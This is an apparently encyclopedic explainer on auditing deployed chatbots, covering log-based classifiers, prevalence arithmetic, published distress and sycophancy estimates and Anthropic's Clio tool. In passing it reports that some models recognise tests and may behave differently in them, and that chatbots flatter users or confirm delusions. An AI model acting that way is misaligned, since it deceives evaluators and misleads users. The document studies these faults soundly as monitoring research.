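# Auditing and Monitoring Chatbots and Virtual Assistants After Release

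## What it means to audit a chatbot that people already use

A chatbot is a conversational AI product open to users, such as ChatGPT or the assistant on a shop's website. Auditing one after its release means checking how the product behaves against a stated criterion, such as not contradicting clinical guidelines when people ask about medicines, or treating customers alike whatever their names suggest about them. Providers, the companies that run chatbots and hold their logs, do this, as do academics, journalists, regulators and, in a less organised way, users who complain. Most large chatbots are also tested before release, but those tests often examine a model, the trained network that produces text, whereas the public uses a system, which is the model together with the instructions, memory, tools, filters and interface that the provider has built around it.

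### The path of one message

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path from a user's question to a chatbot's answer into nine layers. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the app takes in the text and may tidy it. The provider's servers identify the account and route the request. The route can depend on the user's subscription, active features and any experiment the provider has placed them in. The system then adds context, such as the user's saved instructions and earlier conversation, followed by the provider's hidden instructions, called the "system prompt". The provider's settings control how random the wording is and how long the model may reason. Other software schedules the request alongside thousands of others. The model then produces text and may call a tool such as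 web search while doing so. Last, the system formats the answer, attaches citations and may filter what the user reads.

A developer can put the same question to the model through the API, the programming access that most researchers also use. Unlike an app user, the developer chooses whether to write instructions, sets how random the answers are, gets tools only on request, and receives the raw output. Wang and colleagues found that scores from the app and the API differ, but they could not observe the scheduling layer or confirm that both ran exactly the same version of the model.

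Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes some of its system prompts. According to the company's *System prompts*, every conversation on the Claude website and apps begins with a system prompt. Anthropic revises it periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on. An outsider who pastes the published prompt into an API request therefore reproduces one configuration at best.

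A provider can also change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. A biology student who chose Fable 5 would therefore often have been reading Opus 4.8's answers, and a test of the underlying model's biology would have been little help in judging them.

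One objection to testing whole systems is that a higher score doesn't show whether the model or the engineering around it improved. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) accepts this premise but argues that what to test depends on the claim. Evaluators who want to rank models should hold the surrounding system fixed and report it. Claims about how a deployed product behaves require testing the assembled product and stating its tools, memory, prompts and permissions, because the model's name alone does not identify what was tested. Audits of released chatbots nearly always make this second kind of claim.

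### Audit, monitoring and assessment

The word "audit" has a strict sense and a loose one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a property, and call anything that involves either an "assessment". The frontier AI audits they propose also require an independent third party with deep access to non-public information. Few studies of live chatbots would meet these requirements. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the word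 more broadly, counting a company's internal teams and ordinary users as auditors. In this looser sense, a post-deployment audit is any check of a released system against a stated criterion.

The result of an audit depends largely on the criterion it uses. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US criminal justice systems have used to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it wrongly marked them as risky more often. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same thing for each group. Both sides relied on the same data, and more data would not have settled the dispute because they disagreed about which standard the tool had to satisfy.

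Monitoring is the same kind of check, done continuously or at intervals. Brundage and colleagues explain that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because providers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and treating the finding as expired when any of them fails. They also recommend automated monitoring for whatever changes fast, periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

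### What an auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe auditors' access using a scale from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the ability to train it further. They add "outside-the-box" access to documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

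An auditor's level of access depends largely on their institutional role. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, a provider's own teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access. These are typical arrangements, and the categories overlap.

The scale from black-box to white-box access leaves out the record of what people have asked a chatbot already in use and what it answered. An auditor who had all the model's weights but no conversation logs would still not know how often a given failure occurs among users. Logs are closer to outside-the-box access, and a provider can grant or withhold them independently of other kinds of access.

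*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the internals look like, and suits AI because repeated queries are easy to run. The paper also holds that the results necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the system that the public uses. An API query is also black-box access, but to a different system. Casper and colleagues point out that no auditor can cover every possible input, so the choice of prompts shapes the result, and a developer who knows the prompts can patch those answers without fixing the underlying fault. They add that the auditor can't study the system's parts separately. If the question about medicines draws a refusal, the model may have declined or a filter may have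 blocked its answer. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what patients read, but it matters a lot to whoever has to repair the product.

### How audits after release differ from tests before it

Testing and auditing share many techniques, and both can use real or artificial conversations. They differ in what they usually examine and in the conclusions their results can support.

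| | Pre-deployment test | Post-deployment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | A model, or an unreleased version of the system | The live system, as the provider runs it at that moment |
| Source of inputs | Prompts that testers write or select | Real conversations, or an auditor's prompts sent to the live product |
| Quantity estimated | Failure rate on the chosen prompts | Prevalence in real use if the auditor has logs; otherwise the live system's failure rate on the auditor's prompts |
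| Timing | Before launch | Any time after launch, once or repeatedly |
| Users exposed | None beyond the testers | Yes, perhaps long before anyone notices the fault |
| Still open to correction | Everything, including the decision to release | Instructions, filters, routing and tools at once; the model in a later version; past harm not at all |

The quantity estimated causes the most confusion. Prevalence is the share of conversations (or of messages, or of users; the unit has to be named) in which a behaviour occurs. Sort all conversations into kinds, and let w be each kind's share of real use and r the system's failure rate on it. Then

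prevalence = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A pre-deployment test estimates some of the failure rates (the r's), for the kinds of request that its makers thought of. The share of each kind in real use (the w's) depends on what the public asks. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts, and such prompts make up one in 10,000 real conversations. They contribute one failure per 100,000 conversations. If the same chatbot fails on only 0.1% of everything else, the ordinary requests contribute about 100 failures, nearly all of the total, despite their much lower failure rate.

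The difficult set was still useful. A failure that helps somebody make a weapon can matter more than a hundred wrong answers about opening hours, and a provider would rather find it in a test than in its logs. Tests before release also allow clean comparisons, with the same prompts put to two models under the same settings. But they cannot supply the w's, which keep changing as people find new and sometimes hostile uses for a product once they have it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as a case of unintended use that emerged after deployment. The r's can change too, because the live system has layers that the tested model lacked, and because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in one. Providers can measure how well forecasts made before release match real use, and some have.

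Outsiders without logs test the real product, which is an advantage over a benchmark run through the API, but they choose their own prompts and so estimate r's as well. A finding that a chatbot mishandled 30 of 100 scripted conversations does not mean that it mishandles 30% of its users' conversations.

Correcting a chatbot is also different after release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that fixes to a deployed model have to come quickly, which rules out retraining it in full. In practice, providers change the outer layers of the system instead. They can rewrite a hidden instruction or tighten a filter in an afternoon, and each repair changes the system the auditor has just described.

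### Where the practice comes from

The oldest precedent is the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Its opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which favoured the airline's own flights in its listings. In 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

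Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing an algorithm would be enough to audit a modern platform. Programmers who read the published part of Reddit's ranking code disagreed in public about what it did, and an algorithm may cause problems only when it runs on particular data. The first of their five designs is an audit of the code, but the other four study the platform in operation. Researchers can ask users what they encountered or collect it from them, send automated queries, run programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or recruit people as testers. Sandvig and colleagues thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because automated access risked breaching US computer crime law and the platforms' terms of service. All four have counterparts in work on chatbots, from donated conversation logs to simulated users. Auditing platforms was also more adversarial than auditing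 housing, because a housing audit estimated discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an audit of a search engine is in effect an investigation of one company.

The other root is software engineering. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that by 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, a practice that builds automated tests and monitoring into the whole life of a program. MLOps later did the same for traditional machine learning. These tools cover only a small part of what generative AI requires. For example, an uptime monitor raises an alarm when a server crashes, but if a chatbot invents a refund policy in a fluent, well-formed answer, the monitor records a success.

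Generative AI brought the two lines of work together. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint, called for audits of the provider's governance, the model and the applications that run on it, along with continuous checks after release.

### How young the field is

The report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, is the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. Alongside these it reviewed literature, starting from 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until it had 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team coded excerpts from the papers in the same way. The result is six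 categories of monitoring, which a bank's customer assistant can illustrate:

| Category | What it measures | For a bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it quote the right overdraft fee after a model update? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does it still answer within seconds on payday? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do customers mistake its guesses for the bank's commitments? |
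| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can a stranger coax out another customer's balance? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does it give the risk warnings that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Do its suggestions push many customers deeper into debt? |

Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues infer from this that researchers may have neglected the human side. That is plausible but weakly supported, because the workshops gathered people with an interest in the subject, the literature search stopped in June 2025, and counts of remarks do not measure how common or effective any kind of monitoring is.

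The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring are all "nascent". Even basic terms are disputed. One study in the review found that international standards and the EU's AI Act use "AI system" to mean different things, and workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Others said it is often unclear what to monitor, let alone how.

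These methods are missing partly because, unlike many benchmarks, real users' conversations with a chatbot have no answer key. Labels that would identify the wrong answers tend to be late or expensive, or never arrive.

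## Classifiers run on a provider's own conversation logs

A log-based classifier is a program, now usually a prompted language model, that reads a provider's stored conversations and labels each one for a given behaviour, such as flattery by the chatbot or talk of suicide by the user. Because it runs on production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with the released product, it can estimate how common the behaviour is, which scripted prompts cannot do. But its mistakes affect the estimate, and when the behaviour is rare, wrongly flagged conversations can outnumber the real cases.

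### From a definition to a percentage

A provider starts by writing a definition of what the classifier should detect, and the final figure depends heavily on what that definition counts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's view of reality, on a scale from none to severe. They rated failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information as severe. From the same logs, a provider that counted every level above none would report a far larger figure than one that counted only severe cases.

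Next, the provider draws a sample and has to decide whether to sample conversations or users. If it picks conversations at random, someone who chats fifty times a week has fifty chances of being selected. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic drew 1 million conversations and then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000.

Random sampling also wastes effort when the behaviour is rare, since nearly every label goes to a harmless item. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest avoids this. The image-sharing platform has the same measurement problem as a chatbot provider, and few companies have explained their method as fully. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and riskier items get a higher chance of selection.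 The estimate then weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item ten times likelier to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. With the same labelling budget, this raised the share of violating items in the sample six- to elevenfold, while the estimate still covered everything users saw.

The provider then writes instructions for the grader, the language model that will judge whether the behaviour is present. OpenAI published a set of these instructions with *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Under one instruction, the grader checks whether the assistant's message uses a pet name, such as "honey" or "sweetie". The grader receives earlier messages for context but judges only the last one. Under a general rule, it disregards the text of any story that the user wants help writing, because otherwise a novelist's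 love scenes would count as affection for the chatbot.

Labelling often happens in two passes to save money. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade the rest. The first pass kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so roughly a tenth of them never reached the larger model.

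People then label a subset of conversations, ideally without seeing the classifier's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives three measures of the classifier's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that show the behaviour, recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Human labels also contain errors. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with labels settled by policy experts, and a majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

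Privacy makes this step harder with chatbots. Anthropic's staff checked the guidance study's grader by hand on a small set of conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. In an earlier study, Anthropic also compared human and model labels only on conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by reporting a bug. People who send feedback may well differ from those who don't, so error rates measured on their conversations may not hold for everyone else's.

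The provider can use the labels and error rates to estimate prevalence, and can repeat the exercise to track a trend. The grader has to stay the same for the estimates to be comparable. In the Pinterest tests, individual models' recall on one policy ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it, so changing the grader could change the measured rate even if users' experience had not changed. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and records which model, prompt and policy text produced each figure. When the rate jumps, staff rerun the labeling on the same items and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting the change as real.

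### Filters that act and classifiers that count

Providers also run classifiers on conversations still in progress. Anthropic uses one on Claude.ai to scan for suicide and self-harm risk so that the product can direct users to support. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). These systems change how the product responds to an individual user, whereas retrospective classifiers produce statistics about all users.

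The number of errors acceptable in a live filter depends on the action it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, while missing someone in danger may lead to a death, so a provider will accept many false alarms to get high recall. False alarms do much more harm if the filter suspends accounts.

For counting, the priorities are nearly reversed: a classifier needs a very low false-positive rate and a good estimate of its recall, even if the recall itself is mediocre. If a classifier finds half the cases and never flags a harmless conversation, doubling its count gives the right total. One that finds every case but also flags one harmless conversation in 200 may give a useless count.

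How often a live filter fires is therefore a poor measure of prevalence. The count also changes whenever the provider adjusts the filter's threshold. Pinterest separates measurement from enforcement. It uses its enforcement models to help choose the sample but never to label it, and it takes no action against anyone based on the labels used for measurement.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviours

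Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 conversations, and 0.1% of them truly show a given behaviour. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, which most people would call accurate.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 5,895 conversations, but only 900 of them, about 15%, are real cases. If the provider reports the flagged share as the prevalence, it reports 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

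The size of the overcount follows from the definitions. The number of true cases caught equals recall times all true cases, and it also equals precision times all flagged cases. Hence

flagged share / true share = recall / precision

which here is 0.90 / 0.153, or about 5.9. When the two measures are equal, the errors cancel and the count comes out right, even though many individual labels are wrong.

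*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses a classifier to sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by whether the user is asking, getting something done or expressing something. One author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's answers. For the "expressing" class, recall was 0.78 and precision 0.35, so the classifier reported about 2.2 times as many such conversations as the human did. The paper therefore treats the classifier's figure for this class as a noisy upper bound. Overall agreement between the human and the classifier was substantial, so checking only overall agreement would have missed the overcount.

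Where the provider knows the error rates, it can correct the count. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases caught and the false alarms:

apparent rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. In the example, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives the true rate of 0.1%.

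The provider has only an estimate of the false-positive rate. If it estimates 0.55% when the rate is really 0.5%, the corrected prevalence falls to about 0.04%, less than half the true value. This small error has a large effect because the calculation subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size. If the provider estimates 0.6%, the formula returns a negative number. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points at 95% confidence, people would have to read about 76,000 harmless conversations. Dobi and colleagues size their own human checks by the number of harmless items for this reason. Reading that many conversations would be difficult for a chatbot provider that has promised not to read its users' conversations.

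The correction also becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false-positive rate, because the divisor is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The Pinterest team usually reports the uncorrected rate and watches the errors. It applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 85% of the measured rate.

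A classifier with low recall can miss most defects without anyone noticing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judge caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in transaction agents in production. In one case it flagged nothing. Dividing the number of flagged defects by the recall doesn't correct for the misses here, because zero divided by 0.2 is still zero. Average recall is also a poor guide to a type of defect that the judge may never recognise. The paper concludes that a 0% defect rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

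### How many conversations are enough

Even a perfect classifier needs a large sample to detect a rare event. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. A provider that examines 100,000 conversations and finds no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.003%. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 cases daily.

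This limit assumes that the classifier would have recognised every case. If its recall is 20%, the true rate could be as high as about 0.015% even though the classifier found no cases.

Measuring a rate takes more data than ruling one out. Estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 true cases, or some 384,000 randomly chosen conversations. Language models have made samples of this size affordable. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, and by comparing weekly averages it can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate. But a bigger sample reduces only the sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, the resulting error in the estimate will remain even in a sample of ten million.

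### EmoClassifiersV1 and the heaviest users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wanted to know how often people use ChatGPT in emotional ways. They built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 prompted classifiers, and ran about 36 million classifications over more than 3 million conversations. No human read the conversations from the live platform.

The classifiers form two levels. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or wavering self-esteem, and dependence on the chatbot. Twenty specific classifiers look for narrower cues. Twelve of them examine the user's messages, for instance for affectionate language or distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Six examine the chatbot's messages, for instance for pet names or claims of sentience, and two examine an exchange between user and chatbot. Each specific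 classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of those returns a yes. Otherwise the program records a no. This saves a great deal of computing on requests for recipes and code, but it misses pet names in conversations that the linked broad classifiers did not flag.

OpenAI validated the classifiers lightly, checking each against a small set of internal examples and reporting no precision or recall. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics of usage patterns and do not claim high precision for individual conversations. Their best supporting evidence comes from a user survey. Among roughly 400 respondents who chatted mostly in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. So the labels track something that users recognise in themselves, but the survey does not show how many labels are wrong.

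The main analysis concerned Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers enrolled anyone who was among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any day of the study, and followed them from then on. They kept only people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000. For each person, they computed the share of conversations that triggered each classifier.

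Emotional use was highly concentrated. Most of these heavy users triggered most of the classifiers in under 1% of their conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than 50% of their conversations. A platform-wide average would hide this concentration. If all users were equally active, a prevalence of 1% could mean that 1% of each person's conversations were emotional, or that 1% of users had only emotional conversations. Random labelling errors cannot easily explain the concentration, because they would spread activations thinly over all users, but a systematic error might. For example, if the grader mistook one person's long-running role-play for real attachment, it would probably do so every time.

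Long conversations also distort the results in one version of the method, which counts a conversation as positive if any single message triggers the classifier. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per message, a harmless conversation of 50 messages would have a 22% chance of counting as positive. The platform analysis avoided this by having the grader judge each conversation as a whole, but the team used the message-by-message version on conversations from a randomised trial published alongside it. When they adjusted the trial scores for length, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to other users' scores, but the overall pattern held.

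Phang and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 398,707 text and voice conversations from October and November 2024, and most fired three to ten times as often on voice. The trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, gave no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. The researchers suspect that people who want emotional conversation choose voice. Comparing a feature's users with everyone else in the logs mixes the feature's effect with the users' reasons for choosing it.

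### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or attachment.

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
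| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

According to Sharma and colleagues, over 800 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time. On that basis, the estimates correspond to at least 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added. In the suicide row, the message figure includes implicit signs but the user figure does not, so the two columns measure different things.

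OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. A footnote compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI reported the same rate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, if a classifier had 90% recall and wrongly flagged one in 11,000 harmless messages, about half of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI did not give a precision, recall or false-positive rate alongside its estimates, so readers cannot tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

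The user figures may be even less reliable, depending on how OpenAI calculated them from messages. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the typical user sends 50 messages a week. A false-positive rate of one message in 100,000 would then wrongly flag about 0.05% of users every week, not far below the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania.

The announcement also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This shows how uncertain the standard for a good response is, even among specialists. It is not evidence for the estimates, because the experts were not checking whether the classifier had correctly picked out users with signs of psychosis.

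OpenAI also estimated from production traffic that its updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour than the 15 August version. Such a comparison can be more reliable than the estimated rate for either version. If the grader misses the same fraction of bad responses in both periods, the misses don't change the percentage reduction. A constant false-positive rate makes the reduction look smaller than it was. Both points assume that the same grader judged a similar mix of conversations in each period.

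Later updates have covered how the models respond but have not revised the estimates of how many users are in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. By October 2026, the company was reporting that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in tests that simulated extended conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Applying the October 2025 percentages to today's number of users would assume that the users and their habits have not changed.

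### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Sharma and colleagues, two researchers at Anthropic and two from outside the company, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of the conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms they studied, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40% of the traffic. The overall rate could therefore fall if programmers became a larger share of Claude's users, even if Claude treated people who ask about relationships no differently.

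Over 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a moderate conversation graded as severe would pass. The severe rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations, and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce 750 of them. "Fewer than one in a thousand" is a safer reading than 0.076% if the classifier does not miss many cases.

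Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance examined sycophancy, a more common fault in which a chatbot agrees with or praises users more than the facts justify. A classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. People sought such guidance in only about 6% of all conversations, so the sycophantic cases make up roughly 0.5% of the whole sample. Neither the 9% nor the 0.5% is comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because OpenAI counted users and assessed what they wrote, while Anthropic counted conversations and assessed what the chatbot wrote.

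Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them, because the people who send feedback may have changed over the same period.

### What a transcript leaves out

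A transcript records what the user and the chatbot wrote but very little about the circumstances. Someone who asks about lethal doses may be a nurse, a crime writer or a person in danger, and a suicidal user who asks only for help with a cover letter writes nothing that a classifier could detect. Even perfect labels would therefore give only the prevalence of signs in text, which may be higher or lower than the prevalence of the condition itself.

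Consequences are harder to detect because a conversation rarely reveals whether the user came to believe or do something against their own values. Sharma and colleagues therefore measure the "potential" for harm. They also searched for direct evidence, such as expressed regret or an action taken on a false belief, and found that reality distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound, since users who regret following the chatbot's advice have little reason to return and say so. User approval doesn't reliably indicate that a conversation was harmless either, since conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual.

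A single transcript also leaves out the user's other conversations and what the user would have done without the chatbot. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned turning to other sources of support, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. A provider can link one user's conversations over time, as Phang and colleagues did. They found that most users' emotional use stayed level or declined while a minority's rose, but they could not say whether the model or events in those people's lives were responsible.

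### Whether anyone else can check the numbers

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) argues that the public, clinicians and policymakers know so little about chatbots' effects partly because the companies are deliberately opaque. This objection applies to nearly every step of a log-based estimate. The provider defines the behaviour, writes the grader's instructions, runs the grader on logs that only it holds, and decides whether to publish the result. OpenAI's estimates of distress drew wide attention to a real problem, but no outsider can reproduce them.

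Publishing the grader's instructions helps somewhat, because outsiders can run them on other conversations and see whether the labels seem reasonable. OpenAI released the prompts for EmoClassifiersV1, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs. Outsiders still cannot learn the false-positive rate on the provider's own traffic, which depends on how many novelists and nurses use the product and what they ask it.

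Providers could disclose more without exposing anyone's conversations. If they published the raw flagged rate, the estimated recall and false-positive rate, and the number and origin of the human labels behind each estimate, readers could correct the flagged rate and judge how far to trust the result. Pinterest has published its formulas and a simulation that others can rerun, but keeps the absolute prevalence of violating content confidential. OpenAI has published estimates of how common distress is, but without the error rates.

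Privacy makes closer checking difficult, because the surest test of a classifier is for people to read a large random sample of conversations that users believed were private. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which selected outside researchers write questions for Claude to answer about a sample of its users' conversations. The researchers choose what to measure, but Claude still assigns the labels.

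## Finding unknown problems in logs while protecting privacy

A log-based classifier finds only what its instructions describe. If nobody at OpenAI had thought of pet names, EmoClassifiersV1 would never have counted them. Staff could look for other problems by reading a random sample of conversations, but that is slow and exposes private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to search its logs without a fixed list of problems. Clio groups conversations with similar content into clusters. In research use, it shows analysts a description of each cluster but none of the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

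### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Marta, who owns a bakery in a small Swedish town, asks Claude for twelve five-star reviews of her shop, each in the voice of a different customer. Her conversation is in the random sample that Clio processes.

A small language model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done and in which language. Tamkin and colleagues call each attribute it extracts a "facet". The model is instructed to omit names and other identifying details, so Marta's task might become "write positive customer reviews for a small food business".

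Another program turns that sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then forms the clusters. It starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Marta's request ends up in a cluster with several hundred other requests for invented testimonials, from restaurants, plumbers and sellers of phone cases, although nobody had set Clio up to search for fake reviews.

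Clio next discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If Marta and two others had been the only people asking for such reviews, the analyst would not have learned of these requests.

A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary. Its instructions also forbid private details. The title here might be "Write invented customer reviews for small businesses".

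Finally, a model acting as privacy auditor scores each summary from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, 2 that it could identify a specific organisation or community, and 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes anything that scores 1 or 2, so it should remove a title that mentions a bakery in Marta's town.

The analyst sees the remaining clusters in a hierarchy and might find the fake reviews under a broad heading such as "Marketing and business writing". Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49, nearly all of it for the first step.

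### How well the clusters match the conversations

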